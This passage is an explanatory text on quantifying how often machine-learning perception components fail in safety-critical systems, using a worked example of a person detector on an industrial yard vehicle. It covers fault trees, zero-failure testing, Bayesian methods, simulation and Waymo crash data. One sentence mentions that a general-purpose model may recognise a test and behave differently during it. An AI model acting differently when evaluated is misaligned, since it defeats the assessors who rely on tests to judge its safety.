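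The safest course for the yard's engineer is to count encounters instead of frames. The detector fails an encounter if it doesn't report the worker in time for the vehicle to stop. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) similarly allows testers to ignore a missed frame if they can show that it is irrelevant to the driving task. Testers should write down what counts as irrelevant before they start counting, because a loose definition could make almost any detector look safe.

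### Dividing the inputs into cells

A list of three situations is crude. Workers walking in daylight differ in clothing, distance and posture, and the detector's error rate may vary a good deal among them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend an earlier model of their own that takes the division much further. They split all possible inputs into small cells of nearly identical examples and calculate:

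λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + …

Here p is the probability that the next input falls in a given cell, and λ with a number is the error rate inside that cell. The total, λ, is the probability that the component misclassifies the next random input. This is the earlier rate formula with shares of use in place of yearly counts.

Dong and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They make the cells smaller than the gap between examples with different right answers, so that each cell should have only one right answer.
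2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by fitting a smooth distribution to data from use.
3. They generate many slightly altered inputs in each cell and count how often the component gets them wrong.
4. They combine the cells and calculate how uncertain the total is.

The simplest trial used an artificial problem in which a program classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate was 0.30% when the cells were weighted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by use. The second rate was higher because many points fell near the boundary between the classes, where errors are most common. The ordinary test-set error was 1.80%.

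If the test points follow the operational profile, the test-set error and the weighted estimate measure the same thing, yet one is nearly four times the other. Dong and colleagues take the low cell errors as a sign that the program is robust to small changes in its inputs. The low errors may also result from how they label cells that contain no real example. They treat the program's majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a program that is consistently wrong throughout the cell appears to make no errors there.

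They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption wherever a component does worse than guessing. In the yard, it could hide a failure to detect a person. If no labelled picture showed a crouching man in a dark raincoat, and the detector answered "no person" for nearly every variation of him, the method would still record an excellent result.

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The estimate is 0.4891%, and the upper limit, at 97.5% confidence, is 0.4899%. But the listed variance of 0.000004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which would put the limit at about 0.88% by the paper's formula. The published limit matches the formula only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations.

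Photographs are also difficult because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, and a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each picture to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those and tested only a sample of cells. The method then also depends on whether the eight numbers retain what makes a picture hard to classify.

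The model can still provide information that a single accuracy score does not. Dong and colleagues trained one version of a small ground robot's traffic-sign recognition network to resist small changes to its inputs. Its average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and their assessment suggested that such a large loss could outweigh the benefit of the added resistance.

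Later models use fewer, larger groups. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups the demands on a set of language models by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. It also treats the demand profile as uncertain instead of assuming one set of weights. This approach is probably better for a yard, where an engineer can name the conditions that make people hard to detect but could never fill in millions of cells.

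### Bounds on the error for new data

A detector may do well on the examples in a test partly by luck. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* proposes that engineers add a margin to the measured error before they use it in a hazard calculation:

True error ≤ measured error + margin

The inequality holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the resulting hazard rate is too high, the developer collects more data, retrains and recalculates.

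The margin can be very large when the developer measures the error on training examples and the margin has to cover every network of a given type, as in the earlier example of a million years of camera footage. The 2020 proposal suggests that newer bounds, which take account of the particular trained network, may do better. It acknowledges that even these differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude, though they tend to rank networks correctly. A developer could therefore use them to choose between two detectors, but not to tell the yard how many workers the chosen one will miss.

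Bounds from separate test data are much tighter. Suppose a detector misses 100 workers in 100,000 independent test encounters, a measured rate of 0.1%. A general-purpose bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds this margin for 95% confidence:

√(ln 20 ÷ (2 × 100,000)) ≈ 0.39%

The upper limit is then 0.49%, which would mean almost one hazardous action a year in the yard instead of 0.2. A bound designed for counts of rare errors gives about 0.12%, or 0.24 hazardous actions a year. The choice of bound changes the estimate fourfold, so the engineer should record which one they used.

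All of these calculations need independent examples from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, because they show the same person in the same light, so 100,000 frames from 500 short videos are closer to 500 examples than to 100,000. According to the 2020 proposal, there is also a risk that when a developer adds difficult cases to improve the training data, the data may no longer match the conditions of use.

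### A method from sensor safety

Some industrial sensors already have to meet a probability target even though their readings vary with the surroundings. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, adapt a method from IEC TS 62998, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. The component has to satisfy:

P > 1 − L ÷ D

P is the probability that the component's output stays within a safe range, L is the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. The specification groups the results into performance classes from A, which allows about 2.4 unsafe outputs in 1,000, to F, which allows about 2.5 in a billion. A component with safety integrity level 3 needs class E, so at most 2.5 outputs in 100 million may be unsafe.

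For the yard, suppose the vehicle runs for 4,000 hours a year, so D is 200 ÷ 4,000 = 0.05 encounters an hour. If the yard accepts one dangerous detector failure in a million hours, then L ÷ D is 0.00002, and the detector may miss one worker in 50,000. It misses one in 1,000, which is 50 times the limit. The method's main attraction is that a quick calculation gives the developer a target in the right unit, misses per encounter.

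Showing that a component meets the target is much harder. Morikawa and Matsubara give the example of a learned component that measures distance with normally distributed errors. To reach class E, the safe range would have to extend about 5.6 standard deviations on either side of the true distance, or about 56 centimetres if the standard deviation were 10 centimetres.

That conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond the range an ordinary test would sample. A detector that is usually accurate to 10 centimetres might miss a crouching man, and a normal distribution fitted to its usual errors would not predict that. The formula is useful for setting a requirement, but the normal distribution is poor evidence that a learned component meets it. Morikawa and Matsubara note the lack of experience with the approach and say that each industry should discuss whether the specification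 applies.

### The estimate in a fault tree

Even a good estimate for the detector covers only one way the vehicle can fail to stop. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers can't establish the probability of very rare events by counting them, and instead calculate it from component failures. The usual tool is a *fault tree*, which starts from an unwanted event and works down to basic events whose probabilities the engineer can estimate.

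A fault tree joins events with gates. With an OR gate, any one of the events below the gate is enough to cause the event above it, and an engineer can add their probabilities if they are small. With an AND gate, all of the events below must happen, and the engineer can multiply their probabilities if the events are independent.

For the yard vehicle, the top event might be that it doesn't stop for a worker in its path. For each encounter, the basic events could be:

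| Basic event | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| Detector misses the worker | 0.001 |
| Camera or computer fails | 0.00002 |
| Laser scanner fails | 0.002 |
| Brakes fail | 0.0000001 |

The probability that the detector misses the worker, or that the camera or computer fails, is 0.00102. The vehicle gets no command to brake only if the scanner also fails, so the engineer multiplies by the scanner's failure probability, 0.002, and gets 0.00000204. Adding the probability that the brakes fail gives 0.00000214, so the vehicle would fail to brake in about one encounter in 470,000. With 200 encounters a year and half the workers jumping clear, there would be about 0.0002 collisions a year, in line with the earlier estimate.

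The detector's misses account for more than 90% of the total, so a more reliable camera would barely reduce it. But a detector ten times as good would reduce the total only about sixfold, because the other failures would remain. The engineer can also start from an acceptable total and calculate how reliable the detector must be. If the yard accepts one failure to stop in two million encounters, the detector may miss about one worker in 5,600.

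Dong and colleagues use the same procedure for their underwater vehicle, which inspects pipelines and cables. They first search for ways the data passed between the vehicle's parts could be wrong, then link causes to consequences in chains. In one chain, the network misclassifies an object, and the vehicle ends up too close to the equipment it is inspecting. The misclassification enters the tree as a basic event, just as a thruster failure would.

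Only errors that contribute to the top event belong in the tree. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is dangerous but the reverse mostly causes delay. For the yard, the engineer should include the detector's missed encounters in this tree and put its false alarms in another, whose top event is a collision from behind.

A single average can also mislead if several basic events depend on the same conditions. If heavy rain affects both the camera and the scanner, multiplying their yearly averages will underestimate the risk. The engineer can avoid this by calculating the tree separately for rain and dry weather and weighting the results by how often each occurs.

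An ordinary fault tree also doesn't represent when an error happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a vehicle moving through a series of states, including several stages of braking, and allows perception to fail in one stage or in all of them. Accidents were noticeably more likely with a perception failure probability of one in 1,000 than with one in 10,000. Such a model suits a vehicle whose errors are dangerous only at certain moments, but it needs more data than most yards would have.

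### When use differs from the test

Every method described so far assumes that the component will behave in use much as it did on the data used for the estimate. This assumption can fail in several ways, apart from the possibility that a general-purpose model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

The estimate is easiest to update when only the mix of situations changes, because the engineer needs a new count of encounters but no new tests of the detector. In winter, the yard might have 75 encounters a year in daylight, 120 in the dark or rain, and the same five with crouching workers. If the error rates in the table still hold, the total rises from 0.2 to about 0.27 hazardous actions a year.

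The table can't help when the error rate within a situation changes. A scratched lens, a new style of work jacket or a software update could make the old error rates wrong without changing the number of encounters. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile while the system is in use and watching for sudden changes. That would reveal an unusual number of dark pictures, but somebody would still have to label a sample of them to learn whether the detector was missing more people.

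Recent simulations show that error rates can differ widely when the situation is new. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency braking system on collisions that braking could have avoided. The system missed 75 of 140,292 cases, or about one in 1,900, when a vehicle ahead braked. It failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 cases, or about one in four, when traffic crossed the automated vehicle's path.

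The designers intended the system as a last resort and expected the main driving software to handle many of the crossings first. Still, an assessor who had only the first set of test results would have underestimated the failure rate in crossing traffic by a factor of about 450. No statistical margin calculated from those 140,292 cases would have covered the difference, because such a margin allows only for chance variation within the same kind of situation.

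Situations that never appear in the data are worse, since the engineer has neither an f nor an e for them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a method, the imprecise Dirichlet model, that at least limits how common they could be. If a log contains M encounters and m of them belong to some situation, the situation's share of use lies between:

m ÷ (M + s) and (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

The assessor chooses s, often 2, to control how cautious the range is. After a year with 200 logged encounters, the share of crouching workers would be between 2.5% and 3.5%. A situation that has never been logged could still make up as much as 1% of encounters, or about two a year.

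If the detector always failed in that situation, the failures would add two hazardous actions a year, ten times the total in the table. Ten years of logs would reduce the possible addition to about 0.2 a year, which would still double the total. These are upper limits, and the true figure may well be close to zero. But an engineer who reports 0.2 hazardous actions a year without mentioning these limits is assuming that the total already covers every hazardous situation in the yard.

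One response is to keep the component out of unfamiliar situations. The 2020 proposal for probability-based verification takes the idea of an *applicability domain* from chemical risk assessment, where a model may be used only for cases similar to those it learned from. If a detector could withhold its output in unfamiliar situations, the vehicle could slow down instead of relying on a guess. The engineer would then also need to measure how often the detector fails to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

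Developers sometimes propose using the detector's own confidence score for this purpose. Many networks produce scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but Delseny and colleagues warn that this resemblance is only arithmetic. Unless somebody has checked the scores against actual results, a score of 0.99 doesn't mean the answer is right 99% of the time. People can also construct pictures that a network misclassifies with a very high score.

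*Calibration* adjusts the scores until they match the observed frequencies, but they match only on average. Suppose a detector reports a clear path in 1,000 pictures, each with a score of 0.99, and is right in 990 of them. The score is perfectly calibrated. But if one of the ten errors is among 950 daylight pictures and the other nine are among 50 dark ones, the detector is wrong in 18% of the dark pictures.

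Delseny and colleagues describe *conformal prediction* as an alternative that works with an already trained model. The developer takes labelled pictures not used in training, records the score the detector gives the right answer in each, and sets a cutoff that, say, 99% of those scores exceed. For a new picture, the system returns every answer that scores above the cutoff. It may return both "person" and "clear path", in which case the vehicle can brake.

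The guarantee is that the right answer will be among those returned at least 99% of the time, provided the new pictures come from the same distribution as those set aside. This is again an average, so the system could do much worse with crouching workers, and the guarantee no longer holds if the yard changes. A low score may still be a good reason for the vehicle to slow down. Before crediting the vehicle for slowing down in the fault tree, the engineer should check, for each row of the table, how many of the workers it missed in testing had a low score.

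## How much testing does a small probability require?

According to the fault tree, a yard that accepts one failure to stop in two million encounters can use a detector that misses about one worker in 5,600. Someone then has to test whether the detector is that good. The testing required grows in proportion to how rare the failure should be, so it can take an afternoon for one claim and be impossible for another.

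### A test with no failures

Suppose the developer claims that the detector misses fewer than one worker in 10,000. A tester runs n independent encounters, and the detector finds the worker every time. If the true probability of a miss were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ, and a higher miss probability would make it smaller still. To claim with confidence C that the probability is below p, the tester needs enough encounters that:

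(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence and small p, the number of encounters required is close to 3 ÷ p. Showing that the probability is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters without a miss. A yard vehicle that meets 200 workers a year would need about 150 years, while 500 vehicles in similar yards would need less than four months. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of encounters by about half, while making the limit ten times lower increases it tenfold.

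If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Aviation limits the rate of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit therefore takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years to complete those hours.

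The 95% means that a detector exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. The test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses one worker in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without a miss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

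A single miss raises the number of encounters needed from 29,956 to about 47,400, because the chance of seeing no more than one miss must now be at most 5%. If the tester stops after 29,956 encounters with one miss, the data support a limit of only one in 6,300.

A tester who extends the test to 47,400 encounters after a miss, and accepts the detector if there are no more misses, gives a detector exactly at the limit two chances to pass. Such a detector would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the rules in advance. If the developer retrains the detector to remove the cause of the miss, then strictly speaking the count should start again from zero, as for any new version of a program.

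All of this assumes that the encounters follow the operational profile, that they are independent and that the tester notices every miss. If any of these assumptions is false, a longer test can't make up for it.

### The classic limits

Three well-known papers apply this arithmetic to real systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a tester should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

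They also rejected the shortcut of combining separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because a test precise enough to confirm that the programs fail independently would be just as impractical.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit by asking what a clean record lets anyone predict. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, they showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. The reasoning is short. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving s more hours is:

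t ÷ (t + s)

and this equals one half when s = t. A program with a clean record of 1,000 hours would have about a one in a million chance of surviving another billion. An assessor who nevertheless believes that it will survive must have got nearly all of that belief from somewhere other than the test.

Cars are easier to assess because people crash them fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to match US human drivers, at 95% confidence:

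| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if no such event occurs | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. The figures in the last column are so much larger because measuring any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. The death rate for human driving hasn't changed enough to alter these estimates much. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and showing that autonomous cars match that rate would take roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a death.

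Testing software is still useful, because these results only rule it out as the sole evidence for extremely low failure rates. An ordinary fleet can show through testing that it meets a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters. A fleet that shares the job with an independent scanner may not need a stricter limit. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques don't scale up to provide it.

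### Using what the engineer already knows

The zero-failure test does not use what the engineer already knew about the miss rate. In *Bayesian estimation*, they first describe that knowledge as a probability distribution over possible miss rates, called the *prior*, and then update it with the test results to get the *posterior*.

Suppose the same version of the detector has already handled 20,000 encounters in another yard without a miss. The engineer considers the yards similar but not identical, and decides to count each old encounter as half a new one. A common way to write this down is a beta distribution, Beta(1, 10,001), which is what a person with no initial preference among miss rates would believe after 10,000 clean encounters. After n more clean encounters in the new yard:

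Probability that the miss rate is above p = (1 − p)^(10,001 + n)

With p at one in 10,000, this falls to 5% when n is 19,955, so the old evidence shortens the test by a third. The result is also easier to use because it directly describes this detector. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% chance that it misses fewer than one worker in 10,000. If the detector misses one worker during the new test, the engineer can keep the result. The 95% drops to about 80%, and testing can continue.

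The decision to count old encounters at half value is the weak point, because no calculation can justify it. At full value, the new test would need fewer than 10,000 encounters. If nobody ever crouched in the other yard, its record contains no evidence about encounters with crouching people, which cause 70% of the hazardous actions in this yard. The old evidence should then get no weight for those encounters.

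Even a prior that looks neutral contains a strong assumption. Treating all miss rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible means starting out 99.99% sure that the detector misses more than one worker in 10,000. That assumption is cautious here, but a different prior that looks just as neutral could be optimistic, and when failures are rare there is seldom enough data to correct it.

### The worst prior the engineer can't rule out

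In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineer states one belief they are prepared to defend, rather than a whole prior distribution. For example, they might state that there is a 70% chance that the miss rate is no more than one in 100,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer.

Call the stated probability θ and the stated miss rate ε. When the test has no failures, the worst prior is easy to find:

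- It puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest miss rate the statement allows, where a clean test is least likely.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit p, where a bad detector is hardest to expose.

The confidence that the miss rate is within the limit is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε at one in 100,000 and p at one in 10,000, reaching 95% takes these tests:

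| Initial confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An engineer who starts out 50% confident that the detector is good enough needs more encounters under the conservative test than under the plain zero-failure test. The two tests support different conclusions, and in the conservative one the evidence has to outweigh an even chance that the detector is only slightly worse than required. An engineer who starts at 90% needs far fewer encounters than the plain test requires, but most of the final confidence was there before the test began.

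The method's main advantage over ordinary Bayesian estimation is that it guards against a convenient choice of prior shape, though not against an overconfident θ. Dong and colleagues point out that earlier work on combining prior knowledge with road data left open where the knowledge would come from, and they suggest their own cell-by-cell estimate as a source. That would be risky in the yard because the estimate can hide a consistent failure to detect a certain kind of worker.

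The method also reacts very strongly to a miss. The engineer's statement allows the possibility that a good detector never fails, and one miss rules that out. The worst prior therefore puts all of θ at a miss rate of zero, and the confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the engineer has to add a second statement, such as that every detector of this kind misses at least one worker in a million. Even then, one miss in the 23,300 encounters would reduce the confidence from 95% to about 19%, compared with 80% in the ordinary Bayesian example. Whether that is prudent or absurd depends on whether the engineer really has no opinion about the rates in between, and an engineer who does have one should state it.

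### Making rare events common in simulation

Another way to shorten a test is to simulate it and skip the uneventful parts. In *importance sampling*, the tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are and then corrects for the change. Each simulated collision counts with a weight:

weight = real probability of the situation ÷ its probability in the simulation

Suppose a worker steps out from between trailers at very short range in one encounter in 10,000, and the yard vehicle hits one in ten of them. The overall collision probability is one in 100,000, so an ordinary simulation would need a million encounters to produce about ten collisions. If the tester makes these cases half of the simulated encounters, about ten collisions should occur in 200 encounters, which makes the simulation 5,000 times shorter. Each collision then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and the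 estimate is 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 200, which is again one in 100,000.

Ding Zhao, Henry Lam, Huei Peng and colleagues (2017) achieved speed-ups of this order in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They modelled how people cut in front of other cars, using recordings of drivers in Michigan. They then shifted the model towards short gaps and large speed differences, using a search procedure to find the most useful shift. Finally, they weighted the results to correct for the shift. The simulation reached conflicts, crashes and injuries 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving would, so 1,000 simulated miles replaced 2 to 20 million real ones. The study covered only one kind of crash, and the automated car was also a model.

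The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. In the yard example, suppose ordinary encounters also cause a collision once in every 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The 100 ordinary encounters in the simulation would almost certainly include no such collision. The tester would report half the true collision probability and see nothing wrong in the results.

Search methods can help find such situations. In *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*, Michael Felderer of the German Aerospace Center describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm and a human co-worker. Three algorithms searched for scenarios in which the arm came close to the person at high relative speed, and all three found more failures than random testing did. The algorithm that found the most failures found fewer distinct kinds than the other two. These counts can't be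 turned into a probability, because the algorithms search for failures without recording how often each scenario would occur in a real factory.

A more basic objection is that the accuracy of a simulated failure rate depends on the simulator and its model of traffic. If workers actually step out at short range once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, every weight in the yard example is ten times too small, and so is the estimate. Running more simulations would narrow the statistical margin of error but would not correct this mistake.

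A simulation can leave out a whole class of errors. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic against Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate it gives for an average human driver. The driving software was given the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the estimate includes planning errors but not perception errors. A similar test of the yard vehicle would assume that its person detector is perfect, although the detector is the part that most needs testing.

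A rate as high as one crash per 240 miles should also make an assessor question the simulated traffic. The software may be that poor, or the other vehicles may behave in ways that real drivers don't. The assessor can compare how often a common event, such as hard braking, happens in the simulator and on the road. A mismatch would reveal a problem, but a match wouldn't prove that the simulator gets rare events right.

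### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, provides the best current example of a very long test on real roads. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a car with no deaths. A comparison published in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

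Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that US regulators require. For the human benchmark, it uses mileage and police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

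| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and treat the human benchmark as exact. For injuries of any kind, neither chance nor the correction for unreported crashes explains the difference. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

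Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, checked the claim in a different way in *Rise of the machines*. They read written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22% would or might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, and the researchers compared this record with that of human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same areas.

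| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The same 50 million miles are more than enough for the first row but far too few for the last two. An interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference from human drivers, and the cyclist data would fit either a large improvement or a rate more than three times the human one. With the larger mileage, Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where it would expect 65 from human drivers, and 7 that injured pedestrians, where it would expect 93. The definitions differ, but the extra mileage has probably settled whether Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers on the streets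 in the sample.

Being hit from behind matters particularly for the yard vehicle because its needless stops can cause such crashes. This is also where Waymo's advantage is smallest. In Waymo's own data, there were 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected, whether the Waymo vehicle hit another or was hit, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. But human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

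At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total is three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless it is still waiting for police reports on others. If none or one was fatal, the data would favour Waymo quite clearly. If two were, most statisticians wouldn't accept the result as proof, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The benchmark is uncertain too, because nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, where a fatal crash is less likely. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't publish them separately.

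Outside opinion on the wider claim is mostly favourable, with reservations. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport institute, who considers the mileage sufficient to compare crash rates directly. Quartz (2026), citing a Los Angeles Times report, mentions critics who want more independent evaluation and analysts who note that the cars use only mapped city roads and that severe crashes are few. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises other companies for not publishing their mileage, without which nobody can calculate their crash rates.

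Teoh and colleagues add that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries and don't depend on whether anyone is on board. They also warn that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, so beating it doesn't by itself make a car safe.

For deaths, Waymo offers evidence from simulation instead of mileage. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't show how often the software would kill somebody through a mistake no person would make, because records of human crashes wouldn't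 include one.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says this is normal practice in vehicle safety research and correctly notes that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. But the zero-failure test assumes that the software stays the same, and a regulator may need to judge the version now on the road. If that version had driven 20 million of the miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would be expected to have about 0.4 fatal crashes over that distance, so a record of no fatal crashes would provide almost no evidence about whether the latest update had made the cars more dangerous.

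## How much do backups and human override lower the risk?

When no practical test can show that a learned component is reliable enough by itself, engineers usually add barriers such as backups or human override. How much a barrier lowers the risk depends on how many of the component's errors it catches, which can be far fewer than tests of the barrier alone suggest.

The Department of Defense ranks protective measures by how well they tend to work. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then add engineered devices, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. In the yard, a footbridge over the vehicle lane ranks above a laser scanner, and the scanner ranks above instructing the supervisor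 to watch the screen.

### The yard vehicle over its whole life

To see how much the scanner contributes, suppose the yard is busier than before and the detector is better. The vehicle has a working life of 20,000 hours, and a person enters its path 0.2 times an hour, or 4,000 times in all. The detector misses one person in 10,000, and the scanner fails to stop the vehicle in one of every 100 misses. One collision in ten kills the worker or leaves them permanently and totally disabled. The calculation ignores workers who jump clear, and its numbers are again invented:

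4,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0004 catastrophic mishaps per vehicle life

The table compares this result with two less favourable cases.

| | Scanner fails in 1 of 100 misses | No scanner | Scanner fails in 1 of 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed workers per life | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Collisions per life | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Catastrophic mishaps per life | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Probability level | D Remote | B Probable | C Occasional |
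| Code and label | 1D, Serious | 1B, High | 1C, High |

A scanner that catches 99 of every 100 of the detector's misses lowers the risk a hundredfold and moves the hazard from High to Serious. If it catches only 90, the risk is still ten times lower, but the label stays at High. The classification therefore depends on how often the scanner fails when the detector has already failed.

### When the probabilities may be multiplied

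As in the event tree, the scanner's failure probability has to be the probability that it fails when the detector has already missed somebody. An engineer may use the scanner's ordinary failure rate only if the scanner is no more likely to fail after a miss than at any other time. This condition does not hold when there is a *common cause*, which is anything that makes both devices fail together.

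Suppose heavy rain falls during 5% of encounters, but half of the detector's misses happen then. The scanner fails 20% of the time in heavy rain and almost never in other weather. Over all encounters, it fails 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time, and a manufacturer who tested it in a representative mix of weather would correctly report that rate. When the detector has missed somebody, the scanner fails 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. The last column of the table is based on this higher rate. An engineer who multiplied the two published failure rates would underestimate the risk tenfold.

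A second scanner of the same type might not help, because if the same sheet of water blinds both, they still fail together in one of ten misses. Parking the vehicle during heavy rain would work much better, because nearly all the double failures happen then. The yard would lose some working time but could keep its current equipment.

Weather is only one thing that can make the camera and scanner fail together. They may also share a power supply, a computer or a bracket that somebody knocks out of line. Both can also be designed around the same mistaken assumption. If the specification treats anyone out of view as having left, neither device will protect a worker who has crawled under the trailer.

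Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. Valiaveedu also proposes a table that records a neural network's failures separately for each band of input values, for use in a probabilistic risk model. The table is a template without measurements, but such counts would supply the separate figures for rain and dry weather that the yard's fault tree needs.

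### Two ways to misread the result

Dividing 0.0004 mishaps by 20,000 hours correctly gives a rate of 2 in 100 million per hour, but that rate doesn't match a probability table whose levels are defined for a vehicle's whole life. An assessor who looked it up there anyway would choose Improbable, so the code would be 1E and the label Medium instead of Serious. Without a scanner, the hourly rate is 2 in a million, and the same mistake would give Remote and Serious instead of Probable and High.

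The other mistake is to calculate only the collision risk. Suppose the detector also causes 0.05 needless hard stops an hour, or 1,000 over the vehicle's life, and one stop in 1,000 injures someone badly enough that they miss a day of work. That is about one injury over the vehicle's life. The severity is Marginal but the probability level is Frequent, so the code is 3A and the label is Serious, the same as for the collision.

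The next table shows how retuning the detector would change both risks, assuming that the scanner still fails in one of 100 misses.

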